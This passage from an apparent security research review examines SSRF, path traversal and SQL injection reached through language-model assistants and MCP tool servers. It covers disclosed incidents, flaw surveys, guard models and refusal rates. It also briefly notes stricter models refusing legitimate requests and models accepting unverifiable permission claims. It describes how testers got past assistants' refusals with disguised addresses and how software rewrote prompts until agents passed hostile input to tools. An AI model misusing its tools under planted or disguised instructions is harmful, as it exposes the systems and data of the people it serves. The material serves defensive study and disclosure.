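*Silent Egress* (2026), a paper on agents that leak data, argues by contrast that SSRF through a model is more powerful than the older kind because the attacker doesn't need to know specific programming interfaces or their input formats. The attacker can describe the desired behaviour in ordinary language, and the same instruction can work with many different tools.

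The attacks in the two papers require different knowledge. In *Silent Egress*, text on a web page misleads an agent into sending out information it holds, and the attacker presumably knows where the data should go. TicketOracle's attacker wants something inside the network. A model can remove the need to know how to write a request in both cases, but an attacker looking for an internal service still has to find its address.

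### The Librarian

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian classify SSRF through a model as a scenario they constructed by analogy with documented attacks, but security researchers had already reported similar flaws in commercial assistants. The closest match to TicketOracle is The Librarian, a Singapore start-up's assistant for managing email, calendars and documents. Mindgard, the security company that found the flaws, gives its account in *TheLibrarian.io's AI Security Is Checked Out, and Their Disclosure Response Is Overdue*.

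The Librarian had a tool for fetching public web pages. When Mindgard's tester asked it in the chat to fetch a plainly written internal address, the assistant refused, but it accepted the same address in a disguised form. During the tests, the start-up replaced the tool with one that resisted this disguise. The new check examined the address as written, not where it led, and the tester got past it too.

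Through the chat, the tester reached the cloud metadata service, consoles for controlling programs on the server, and the login page of a database administration tool. Mindgard stopped there and reported the flaws. The work had taken less than two days.

The assistant gave the tester some of the information that TicketOracle's attacker had to know already. When asked, it listed its tools and the inputs they accepted. It also described its internal design, including the numbers of some ports that its components used. Mindgard suspects that the model invented parts of this description, but a program was listening on at least one of those ports. A beginner could have asked the same questions, since they required no technical vocabulary.

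A beginner would have had more trouble getting past the refusal, because the disguises that worked relied on obscure features of network addresses that the tester, a professional, already knew. A beginner might also have missed the importance of an administration page the assistant found. The Librarian therefore made the flaw easier to find and internal services easier to reach, but getting past the defences still took technical knowledge.

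*The Librarian does not secure its interface* (2026), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that helps researchers and companies disclose flaws, lists four vulnerabilities in the fetching tool. An attacker needed an account with the service but no special privileges. The centre says the start-up has fixed all the flaws and now has an outside company fetch web pages, so these requests should no longer start inside the start-up's own network. The centre also says an attacker could use the database page to log in to the internal system. This claim goes further than Mindgard's evidence, because the tester saw the login page but did not try to get past it.

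### Other deployed assistants

In two better-known products, the attacker didn't have to persuade a model. One was ChatGPT, which lets users build custom versions, called custom GPTs, and connect them to outside services. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*, security engineer Jacob Krut found that ChatGPT did not properly check the addresses users entered for these connections. Krut used the flaw to get an access token from the metadata service, and the token could have given access to cloud infrastructure that OpenAI uses. OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and quickly fixed it.

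The other product was Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own chatbots. A builder can set the chatbot to send a web request when a user enters a certain phrase. Microsoft had blocked requests to sensitive internal addresses. Tenable's researchers tried several common ways around the block without success, then got past it by combining two weaknesses in how Copilot Studio handled web requests. They obtained access tokens and used them to get the keys to an internal Microsoft database. Outsiders could not contact the database directly, but Copilot could, so the researchers were able to read and write data there.

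Several customers shared the infrastructure behind Copilot Studio, although Tenable found no other customer's data immediately accessible. According to Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* (2024), the company reported the flaw on June 21, 2024, Microsoft rated it critical, and versions after July 31 were no longer vulnerable. Customers did not have to do anything. The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2024), lists no known exploitation.

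These two cases are weak evidence that plain language has replaced technical skill. Krut and Tenable entered addresses in settings pages, much as they would have in an older web application, and Tenable's method required detailed knowledge of web requests and Microsoft's cloud. The cases do show that AI products give many people access to tools that send requests from inside a company's network. Anyone who could set up a custom GPT or a Copilot Studio chatbot could reach the vulnerable feature.

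SSRF can also help an attacker get data out. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a 2026 attack called SearchLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which businesses use to search their own email and files. The attack used three weaknesses. The last was SSRF in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which let the attacker get past a restriction on where a web page may send data. Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical and fixed it. The model had access to the private data, but the SSRF was in a separate and much older product.

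Several open-source assistants have had simpler versions of the flaw. According to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2025-69222*, the default settings of LibreChat, an open alternative to ChatGPT, did not restrict which services an agent could contact, so agents could reach internal components. NVD's *CVE-2025-2828* describes a similar omission in a set of request tools for LangChain, the framework that Pedro and colleagues tested. OSV's *OpenClaw affected by SSRF in Image Tool Remote Fetch* (2026) describes the same type of flaw in the part of a personal assistant that fetches images.

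Open WebUI, a program for running a chatbot on one's own server, did have a filter to block internal addresses. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-88001* (2026) explains that some versions checked the address a user gave but not the address a website then redirected the request to. The first check on The Librarian's new tool failed for a similar reason. The developers of all four open-source projects have released fixes.

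On November 25, 2026, Japan's vulnerability database announced a server-side request forgery flaw in Gennai Web, which the country's Digital Agency publishes as open-source software for using generative AI. Version 1.3.4 fixes the flaw, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」の公開版にSSRFの脆弱性 JVN公表、v1.3.4で修正* (2026).

Researchers found most of these flaws before any attack was publicly reported. ThaiCERT's *SSRF Vulnerability in Open-Source ChatGPT Developed by Chinese Developer Exploited in Attacks* (2025) describes an exception, a flaw in a program that has ChatGPT in its name but isn't OpenAI's product. The security company Veriti recorded 10,479 attack attempts in one week, all from a single internet address. That many attempts from one address suggests an automated script, which takes no skill to run and can work without a language model. The count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded or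 whether any went through the chatbot.

The flaw also occurs in ready-made tools that developers connect to their assistants. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that one researcher found SSRF in tool servers from organisations including Google, JPMorgan and an Indonesian city.

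## Path traversal and the other old flaws in tool servers

Tool servers have SQL injection and path traversal flaws as well as the SSRF found at Google and JPMorgan. MCP standardises how a model calls a tool but leaves the tool's safety checks to whoever writes it. Attackers can exploit some of these flaws through a model. To exploit others, they must connect to the server directly, as they would to any older network program. A direct connection involves no natural language, so a flaw that requires one is not evidence either way on whether language models have made attacks easier for beginners.

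### How file tools repeat the old mistake

A file tool takes a path from the model, opens the file and returns its contents. Whoever sets up the tool names a folder it may use, and the tool has to check that every path leads into that folder. The path may come from a user's request or from a document the model has just read, so the tool needs the same check as an old website that let visitors name a file.

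Anthropic, which created MCP, got this check wrong in its own filesystem server. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in a public collection of security advisories, the server could open files outside the permitted folder if their paths began with the same characters as the folder's own path. If the permitted folder was called "reports", a neighbouring folder called "reports-private" would pass. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes a second flaw, in which the server could leave the permitted folder by following symbolic links, entries that point to something stored elsewhere. Cymulate, the security company that discovered both flaws, warns that the second could let an attacker run programs on the machine. Version 2025.7.1 fixed both.

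An outsider would normally have to exploit these two flaws through a model's tool call. People usually install this kind of server on their own computer, where the AI application starts it, and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains that outsiders cannot connect to servers that run this way. The user gains little from exploiting the flaws, because the files are already theirs. The more likely attacker is someone who plants instructions in a document the model will read. That attacker has to know or guess which file to ask for, and the first flaw also requires a neighbouring folder with a suitable name.

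Anthropic made a simpler mistake in its server for git, the program developers use to track changes to code. *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* (Kennedy, 2026) describes three flaws that became public in January 2026. Users could restrict the server to one folder, but in two of the flaws, the server never checked that the requested path was inside it. In the third, it passed unchecked input to git. Kennedy, who works for the security company Endor Labs, writes that an attacker could hide instructions in a project's documentation or a bug report, which might lead the model to call the faulty tools. Anthropic publishes this server as an example for other developers, who may have copied its mistakes.

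### One server, two ways in

The open-source server mcp-atlassian connects models to Atlassian's Confluence, where companies keep shared documents, and Jira, where they track tasks. One of its tools downloads files attached to Confluence pages. NVD's *CVE-2026-27825 Detail* explains that the tool would save a file anywhere the server had permission to write. An attacker who controlled both the file and its destination could make the server run a program they chose.

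Attackers could exploit this flaw in two ways, according to GCVE's *GHSA-XJGW-4WVW-RGM4* (2026). The server required no login by default when set up to accept network connections, so anyone on the local network could call the tool directly. The server would then use its own Confluence account for the caller, which made it a confused deputy. An attacker without access to that network could instead plant instructions in a Confluence page and wait for someone's assistant to read them. The instructions could be in plain English, but they had to tell the model where to save the file, and only someone with technical knowledge would know which location would make the program run.

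Attackers could exploit a second flaw in the same server only through a direct connection. NVD's *CVE-2026-27826 Detail* describes SSRF in the code that receives web requests, "not in any MCP tool handler". An attacker had to add two special fields to a request, which nobody can do by typing into a chat, so only the download flaw is relevant to plain-language attacks. The two flaws became public on the same day in March 2026, and version 0.17.0 fixed both.

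Four months later, the project fixed the reverse of the download flaw in version 0.22.0. The upload tool would read any file the server could open and attach it to a Confluence page. GitLab's *GHSA-g5r6-gv6m-f5jv* (2026) again gives two routes, a direct call by someone with a login or a call by an AI agent that planted text has manipulated. The developers had evidently corrected the path check in the download tool without checking the upload tool.

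GitLab's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) explicitly describes an attack through the model. It covers SSRF in Markdownify, a server that converts web pages into plain text. An attacker can write a prompt that leads the model to call the conversion tools with an address the attacker chose. The developer later blocked private addresses, but *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this first fix could still be bypassed.

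### Akamai's three database servers

Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, used an AI-assisted tool to examine about 300 official MCP servers and reported flaws in three that connect models to databases.

Apache Doris is a database for analysing large amounts of data. Its MCP server checked who was calling and inspected each query, but did not check the field for the database name. The server put whatever was in that field at the start of the SQL command, and inspected only the first part of the command. Apache released a fix for this ordinary SQL injection flaw in December 2025.

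The flaw is in an input to a tool, so the attack could come through a model's tool call or a direct request from a program with a valid login. Akamai says an attacker needs access to a client connected to the server, but describes no test in which a prompt made a model send the harmful input. The attack would probably take more knowledge than the one on Pedro and colleagues' job marketplace, where a visitor could simply ask for a table. On the Doris server, the attacker would have to get the model to put SQL into a field meant for a name.

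Akamai describes attackers connecting directly to the other two servers. The server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, could accept network connections without a login. It checked only that a query began with the SQL word for reading data, so anyone who could reach it could read any table. StarTree, the company behind the server, added an optional login in October 2025. Akamai says this makes the flaw less severe but leaves the weak query check in place. Alibaba's server for its RDS database service had a tool that disclosed table names and structure to any caller, and Alibaba decided not to change it.

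Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem, but three in about 300 would be a fairly low count if its search found no others. The table shows how an attacker could reach each of the flaws described so far.

| Flaw | Through a model's tool call | By direct connection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filesystem server: path checks | Yes | Not normally, because it runs on the user's computer |
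| Anthropic's git server: path checks and unchecked input | Yes | Not the reported route |
| mcp-atlassian: saving and reading files | Yes | Yes |
| mcp-atlassian: SSRF | No | Yes |
| Markdownify: SSRF | Yes | Not the reported route |
| Apache Doris: SQL injection | Possible, but not demonstrated | Yes, with a login |
| Apache Pinot: open database queries | Not the reported route | Yes |
| Alibaba RDS: open table details | Not the reported route | Yes |

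### What the surveys counted

Security companies have done most of the surveys of tool servers, and their results range from a few per cent to more than 80%. Endor Labs, whose figures Kennedy reports, looked for risky functions in the servers' code. CloudSEK cites a BlueRock survey of SSRF. Securin and Enkrypt AI counted servers with path traversal.

In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of Trend Micro's TrendAI had AI agents search for flaws in more than 19,000 code repositories (online folders that each hold one project's code), then checked a sample by hand. A second TrendAI study, *Stars Don't Save You*, matched the results of that search to servers listed in four public directories.

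Two other studies tried to exploit the flaws. Padilla tested servers running on the internet by sending them requests directly. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) searched open-source code for flaws and then attacked the servers through an AI agent.

| Survey | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endor Labs, reported by Kennedy | 2,614 servers | Servers using file operations "prone to" path traversal | 82% |
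| Securin | Servers it scanned | Servers with path traversal | 1,219, or nearly half |
| BlueRock, reported by CloudSEK | Over 7,000 servers | Servers vulnerable to SSRF | 36.7% |
| TrendAI | 9,695 servers | Security issues of ten types | 4,982 issues in 2,259 servers |
| Enkrypt AI | Servers it scanned | Servers with path traversal | 19% |
| Oliveira and Fiser | 2,287 flaws flagged by AI | Flaws confirmed by hand as exploitable | 93, or 4.1% |
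| Padilla | 414 live servers | Flaws found by direct requests | 68 |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | New flaws triggered through an AI agent | 106 |

Academic researchers have also counted flaws that were already public. Shi and colleagues gathered 53 flaws in 45 servers. Just over half were command injection, in which a server wrongly runs part of its input as an operating-system command. Nine were path traversal, three were SSRF and two were SQL injection. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) also found command injection and path traversal among the most common types. Both teams searched public vulnerability records up to February 2026 and started with almost the same number, 116 and 119, but Shi and colleagues kept 35 and the other team kept 24. Deciding which records to keep is hard partly because "MCP" also stands for other things. These counts depend on what people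 have looked for and reported, so they can't show what share of all servers is vulnerable.

### Prone, flagged and exploitable

Endor Labs' 82% mainly measures how many servers handle files. Opening a file is dangerous only if the program fails to check the path, but the survey would count even a server with a perfect check as using an operation "prone to" path traversal. The survey also found that only 6% of servers used functions associated with SQL injection. Yet SQL injection was the most common type among the flaws that Oliveira and Fiser confirmed by hand, at 26%, ahead of path traversal at 19%. The two studies covered different servers, but the reversed ranking suggests that the number of servers using a risky function is a poor guide to how many use it unsafely.

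Others tend to drop these careful wordings when they repeat the figures. Kennedy writes that 34% of servers "use sensitive APIs related to" command injection, meaning risky functions. CloudSEK, describing the same survey, writes that 34% "are susceptible to" it. CloudSEK also calls the servers in BlueRock's 36.7% vulnerable to SSRF, while OpenClawAI, a less authoritative website, calls them "potentially vulnerable". According to OpenClawAI, BlueRock did exploit one server, Microsoft's MarkItDown, to reach a cloud metadata service. That is evidence that MarkItDown was vulnerable, but not that the other 2,500 or so servers in the 36.7% were.

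Calling code flagged is a stronger claim than calling it "prone", because a person or program has examined the code and judged it unsafe. Oliveira and Fiser's study shows how many of these judgements can be wrong. Their first agent, which used Google's Gemini, reported 17,558 flaws. It tended to report every possible problem, despite instructions not to. The researchers asked the same model to be more critical, which left just over 15,000. They then gave a random sample of 2,287 to another agent, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 and kept 438. They checked those by hand and confirmed 93.

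More than half of the 438 failed because the agent ignored the context. For example, it reported SQL injection that let a caller change a database, even though the server already allowed the caller to do that by other means. Another 17% were reports of missing logins, which the researchers had told the agent to ignore because most tool servers lack them. About 5% were real flaws that an attacker was very unlikely to exploit.

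The 4.1% is therefore a share of AI-generated flags, and it can't be compared directly with Endor Labs' 82% of servers. Oliveira and Fiser confuse the two units when they apply the 4.1% to 19,000 repositories and estimate about 770 exploitable flaws, which they elsewhere call vulnerable repositories. The rate should apply to the roughly 15,000 flags from which they drew the sample, which gives about 610 flaws. The 93 confirmed flaws appear to come from 68 repositories, so the same method gives at most about 450 vulnerable repositories, or a little over 2% of the 19,000. The true number of flaws could be higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 flags that the last agent discarded. If that agent missed 40% of the real flaws, the upper limit that the researchers consider, the estimate would rise from 610 to about 1,000.

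TrendAI's later figure of 4,982 issues is closer to a count of flags. *Stars Don’t Save You* calls the affected servers "confirmed", but the issues come from the earlier automated search, in which people checked only a random sample. The most common issue is a missing login, with 2,054 cases. The three flaws discussed here account for 1,513 cases: 880 of access to arbitrary files, 422 of SSRF and 211 of SQL injection. The 4.1% rate may not apply to this list, since TrendAI may have filtered it differently. TrendAI also found that popular servers had about as many issues on average as obscure ones, and that servers verified by a directory were little better than the rest.

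People can also disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-wm45-qh3g-v83f* (2026) explains that when mcp-atlassian runs on a user's own computer, its upload tool is supposed to read any file the user names. When the server runs elsewhere and serves several people, the same code lets one of them read files belonging to the server or to other customers. A survey of the code alone cannot show which situation applies. Companies disagree about other cases. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* says Microsoft rejected its report about MarkItDown because the product was working as intended, while Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* presents SSRF in MarkItDown as a case study of an old web flaw "in new packaging".

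Padilla avoided some of these problems by testing live servers, although the standard of proof varied. The evidence for one SSRF finding was an 11.9-second delay from a server that normally answered in 0.3 seconds. This suggests that the server tried to contact an internal address, but doesn't show what an attacker could have obtained. The 68 flaws affected at most 16% of the 414 servers, and fewer if some servers had more than one. Padilla also found that 92% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, a common login standard. The study assumes an attacker who sends requests straight to the server, so the results show how exposed these servers are to people who already know how to do that.

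### Flaws that researchers triggered through a model

Sun and colleagues ran the strictest test of whether an attacker can exploit a flaw through a model. Their software searched each server's code for places where input could reach a dangerous function without a proper check. It then wrote prompts, gave them to an AI agent connected to the server, and revised them based on the results. They counted a flaw only if the hostile input reached the function and had a visible effect. Using GPT-5.4, they confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws in 39,884 repositories, about one for every 376.

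That is far below the rate implied by Oliveira and Fiser's study, about one exploitable flaw for every 31 repositories. The requirement that attacks go through a model may explain some of the difference. But Sun and colleagues also counted only new flaws. They covered command injection, SSRF and path traversal, but not SQL injection, the most common type in Oliveira and Fiser's study. Their low rate is therefore not evidence that models stop most attacks.

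Another of their results suggests the opposite. They tested the software on 130 servers with known flaws and triggered at least one flaw in 120 of them. Only 63 of the 130 came from earlier public records. The software itself appears to have found the rest, which would make the test easier. Even if all ten failures were among the 63, it would have succeeded on 84% of those. If a tool server has a flaw of one of these types, an attacker with enough skill or the right software can usually reach it through a model.

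In one path traversal case, the agent replaced the hostile input with an ordinary project number, and the software writing the prompts took five rounds to find one that worked. In a command-injection case, the agent changed the unusual characters to make them harmless, and the software took eight rounds. This is the reverse of laundering, because the model turned a hostile request into a harmless one. An attacker targeting such a server would need to know the syntax that the old flaw requires and also stop the model from correcting it. The prompts that worked were in natural language, but the software that wrote them could read the server's code and see exactly what the agent had sent.

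Shi and colleagues come closest to measuring a success rate. They wrote 792 attack prompts for 130 tools, based on the flaws they had collected, and tested them on OpenAI's GPT-4o. With no added protection, 56.6% of attempts succeeded. The rate fell to 2.2% when the model had to reconsider each tool call before making it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models could do better or worse. The prompts also came from researchers who knew each flaw, and many used jailbreaks, known techniques for getting past a model's safety training. The 56.6% figure combines jailbreaks with more direct requests, so it does not show how often an ordinary request would work.

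TrendAI says "a carefully crafted natural language query" could trigger SQL injection in one vendor's tool servers, but reports no test of this. None of the surveys measured how often people without technical knowledge can trigger the flaws. Researchers could measure this using the 93 flaws that Oliveira and Fiser confirmed by hand, with some beginners working through a model and others connecting to the servers directly.

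## How far models and model-based guards block attacks

Some of the attacks described so far were stopped by the model rather than by a check in the application's code. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 would not fetch internal addresses for TicketOracle's attacker, and in one test of a tool server the agent replaced a hostile file path with an ordinary project number. An old web form would have passed on the same input unchanged. A language-model front end might therefore make the old flaws harder to exploit, at least if the model is reliable and attackers can't keep trying.

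### How a model can stop an attack

A model can react to what a request would do, as well as to the suspicious characters that an older filter looks for. A ticket buyer's request to delete another customer's account is suspicious however it is worded, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests may turn it down. Pedro and colleagues count this training among the obstacles to writing a working attack. But the model has to judge a request partly by what the attacker tells it. The chatbot at the job marketplace accepted a visitor's false claim to be another user, and The Librarian refused a plainly written internal address but fetched the same address when it was disguised.

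A model can also do less harm if the application limits what it can pass on. If TicketOracle's tool accepted only an event number, an attacker could not pass it an internal address. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend this design, in which the model specifies an event and the application chooses the address. Most of the protection then comes from the code, which has to check that the model supplied a number. Without such a check, the Apache Doris server put whatever its database name field contained into an SQL command.

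Models can also block attacks unintentionally by garbling them. Many older exploits depend on exact characters, and a model that rewrites its input may remove or change one. This mostly hinders people who paste in an attack string they don't understand, because they can't tell what went wrong. Sun and colleagues' software got around it by checking how the agent had altered the text and rewriting the prompt. Garbling also does little to stop an attacker who asks for data in plain language, since the model then writes the exact syntax itself.

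### Refusal or confusion

An attack can fail even if the model does not recognise it. When Pedro and colleagues repeated their attacks on several models, the weaker ones often responded to complex prompts with errors, made-up content or output in the wrong format. LangChain requires output in a strict format, and a deviation can stop the program with an error. Counting only successful attacks does not separate these crashes from refusals.

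PaLM 2 and Llama 2 replaced another user's email address before making mistakes in the attack, so those mistakes would not have protected the victim.

Protection that comes from a model's confusion may also disappear when a developer upgrades, because a better model follows complicated instructions more accurately, including an attacker's. The two hired analysts generally found GPT-4 harder to attack than GPT-3.5, but found some indirect attacks harder on GPT-3.5, the weaker model. Pedro and colleagues do not explain why, and confusion is only one possible reason.

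Researchers can tell refusal from confusion by recording what the model did as well as whether the attack succeeded. In TicketOracle's port-probing test, Claude Opus 4.6 explained why it would not help and never made the request, which is good evidence of a refusal.

### A second model as a guard

A developer can add a second model to look for attacks instead of relying on the main one. Pedro and colleagues built such a guard against planted text, such as instructions hidden in a job advert. The guard reads the results of the chatbot's database query before the chatbot does. If they seem to contain an attack, the application stops and can show an error message or a prepared reply. The guard has no access to the database.

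The researchers tried three versions. The first received only the query results, and the second also received the user's question. The third received both and had to write a sentence of reasoning before its verdict. They tested each version with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 60 malicious prompts that the hired analysts had written. They also tested Rebuff, an open-source detector for prompt injection in general.

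| Guard | Attacks detected with GPT-3.5 | Attacks detected with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Query results only | 55% | 98% |
| Results and the user's question | 88% | 95% |
| Results, question and a sentence of reasoning | 100% | 93% |
| Rebuff | 78% | 80% |

GPT-3.5 needed the extra information, while GPT-4 did well from the start. The researchers chose the third version, which caught all 60 attacks with GPT-3.5. It missed four with GPT-4, but that difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the weaker model is the better guard. Even a perfect score on 60 prompts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a guard that misses about 6% of similar attacks.

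Rebuff combines a model's judgement with a search for known patterns and a comparison with stored examples of earlier attacks. It outperformed only the simplest version of the guard running on GPT-3.5. Pedro and colleagues suggest this is because Rebuff's instructions to its model do not mention SQL, and because its stored examples are less useful when the malicious text sits among rows of ordinary data. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had a similar problem with Guardrails AI, a collection of ready-made checks for language-model applications. One check suited SQL injection, but the others did not directly apply to most of the attacks they studied.

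Pedro and colleagues also tested their chosen version on 150 harmless query results, because a guard that flagged everything would catch all 60 attacks too. It raised no false alarms, but GPT-4 had made up these query results, and real data is likely to be messier. Even if they were typical, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 2.4%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a chatbot that answered 10,000 questions a day would wrongly block about 240 of them. Stricter models can also refuse legitimate requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in a coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also turned down more requests that it should have accepted.

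Pedro and colleagues made the guard faster by putting a small classifier, trained only to recognise prompt injection, in front of it. If the classifier detects an attack, the application stops at once. Otherwise, GPT-3.5 checks the results as before. This cut the total running time by more than half without changing the scores on the 60 attacks or the 150 harmless results. On a larger set of 1,120 malicious prompts, the combined guard detected all but five (99.55%).

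That figure is a better measure of how the guard handles familiar attacks than new ones. A model produced many of the 1,120 prompts by rewording ones the analysts had written to fool the chatbot, not a guard. Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that the guard can make mistakes and that a targeted attack might get around it. The guard also inspects only what the database returns, so it was no defence against a visitor who simply asked the job marketplace's chatbot for the users table.

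Newer guards also score highly, but their scores have similar limits. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak "in over 99% of cases". That jailbreak had led the US government to impose export controls, so Anthropic knew which jailbreak the classifier had to catch. The score doesn't measure how well the classifier would catch an unreported jailbreak.

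Developers can also use more than one guard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes two in its coding tool, Claude Code. One inspects incoming data for planted instructions before the model acts on it, and the other blocks tool calls that look dangerous. If each guard missed 1% of attacks and their misses were unrelated, one attack in 10,000 would get past both, compared with one in 100 if they missed the same attacks. Guards that work on different material, as these two do, are less likely to miss the same attacks, but multiplying their failure rates may understate the risk if they haven't been tested together.

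### What happens when attackers keep trying

An attacker who can try repeatedly can get past a guard that misses only 0.45% of attacks. If each attempt independently has a 0.45% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.9955¹⁰⁰, or about 36%. It passes 50% at 154 attempts and reaches about 99% at 1,000.

The guard let through five of 1,120 different prompts, or 0.45%. Real attempts are not independent, because those five would probably get through again if resent, and the others would probably fail again.

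Suppose the guard always gave the same verdict on the same text. An attacker who picked one of the 1,120 prompts at random and sent it 100 times would have a 0.45% chance of success, while one who sent 100 different prompts from the set would have about a 37% chance of at least one success. An attacker who had one of the five successful prompts would succeed every time.

Attackers who adapt to a defence can improve their odds with each failed attempt. The application's owner can lower those odds by suspending an account after a few alarms, which would particularly hurt a beginner who has to work by trial and error.

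Suspending accounts is less useful against planted text, because the attacker may not need an account. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends an email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes. Every assistant that summarises one of those inboxes will read the text. The attempts are not independent, because the messages are identical and many of the assistants may use the same model, so most of the assistants could resist the attack or most could fail.

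### Newer models

Models have become harder to manipulate since Pedro and colleagues tested theirs in 2023. At TicketOracle, simply telling a model to ignore its instructions no longer worked reliably. However, the same approach had already failed against GPT-3.5 when its prompt prohibited changes to the database.

Newer models that resisted these simple prompts still failed in other tests, so no single refusal rate describes a model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both resisted every attack at TicketOracle. But *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a web page summarising Anthropic's results, reports that attackers fooled Opus 4.6 on about 18% of first attempts in a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that organises competitions to attack AI models. The SQL that Wang and colleagues planted worked in 12 of 25 attempts against an assistant using GPT-5.2.

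The later results are much better. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company that reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives results for coding agents facing attacks that adapted to the model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the results OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Sol on October 7. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
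|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | About 18% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | About 14% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.1% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding agents | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
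| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding agents | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of direct injection | 0.01% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross |

Only rows from the same test can be compared. In the Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate against Mythos Preview stayed near zero even when attackers had 100 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost 10%. This suggests that the few successes came from particular weak points, and that attackers gained little by trying again elsewhere.

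Direct attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded about once in 10,000 attempts, and indirect ones about once in 35. The easiest attack for a beginner is to type a request into a chat window, and on these figures a recent model almost always resists it if the request conflicts with the developer's instructions. Planting text that a model will read later is much more likely to work, but the attacker has to find somewhere to put the text and usually can't watch what happens. A direct request can also succeed without any injection if the developer never told the model to refuse it, as at the job marketplace with LangChain's default template.

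Gray Swan has since made a harder benchmark with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several AI companies. It contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, covering 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on many models and were meant to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing or deleting data. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 is its most robust model so far on this benchmark.

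Comparisons between companies are less certain. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special guards against prompt injection, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such guards. Models that contestants attacked also tend to do worse, because some of the attacks were tailored to them.

High scores on older tests may now be weak evidence that a model resists attacks. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's latest models had already reached the top of commonly used tests, so the company trained another model to find new attacks. PromptArmor, an AI security company, still found successful attacks on leading models from every provider when it gave them long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its *FrontierBreach* reports that no other known benchmark had produced a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor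 has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but a single working attack is enough to show that a model can fail.

Newer models are not better in every respect. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than the earlier Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of permission that it could not check. TicketOracle's attacker made this kind of claim. Anthropic had also described Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to two earlier models in resisting malicious use and attacks on agents, although Mythos 5 had the best result on Gray Swan's benchmark at the time.

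These benchmarks measure how often a model follows a hostile instruction, without separating out SQL injection, path traversal or SSRF. The damage then depends on what the model's tools can do. The lower rates are good evidence that an attacker now needs a better prompt, or more luck, to get a leading model to misuse its tools. They are weaker evidence that a model will block requests that look ordinary, such as asking a shop's chatbot for someone else's order. A model has no reason to refuse such a request if it can't tell whose order it is.

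### Who controls the refusals

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian object to relying on refusal mainly because it varies between vendors "in ways the application cannot control". An application's owner can choose a model and write its instructions, but the company that trained the model decides most of what it will refuse. An update, or a switch to a cheaper model, may alter that behaviour without any change to the application. The owner can retest each time, but only against attacks the testers have thought of.

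Progress at the leading companies also doesn't protect applications that use older models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested some older models because they were still widely used. Even an application built on a recent model may not get all of the model maker's protections. Anthropic uses its detectors for planted instructions in many of its own products, but a company that builds a chatbot on Claude can't assume the chatbot has them.

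A guard gives the owner more control, because the owner decides what it inspects and what happens after an alarm. But if the guard is a language model, its output depends on the same kind of training as the model it protects, and its maker can change that output too.

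## Which older defences miss these requests and which still work

Older defences that inspect a visitor's text often miss attacks that go through a model, but those that check what a database, file system or network client is about to do still work. An attacker may be able to get a model, or another model that guards it, to allow a request, but no prompt lets a database account delete a table it lacks permission to delete.

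### How a hostile request comes to look legitimate

Laundering can defeat older defences in four ways. The visitor's text need not contain any attack syntax. The resulting request comes from a component the application trusts. The code behind the model may treat the model's output as safe. The logs may list the application as the source instead of the attacker. Researchers have measured some of these much better than others.

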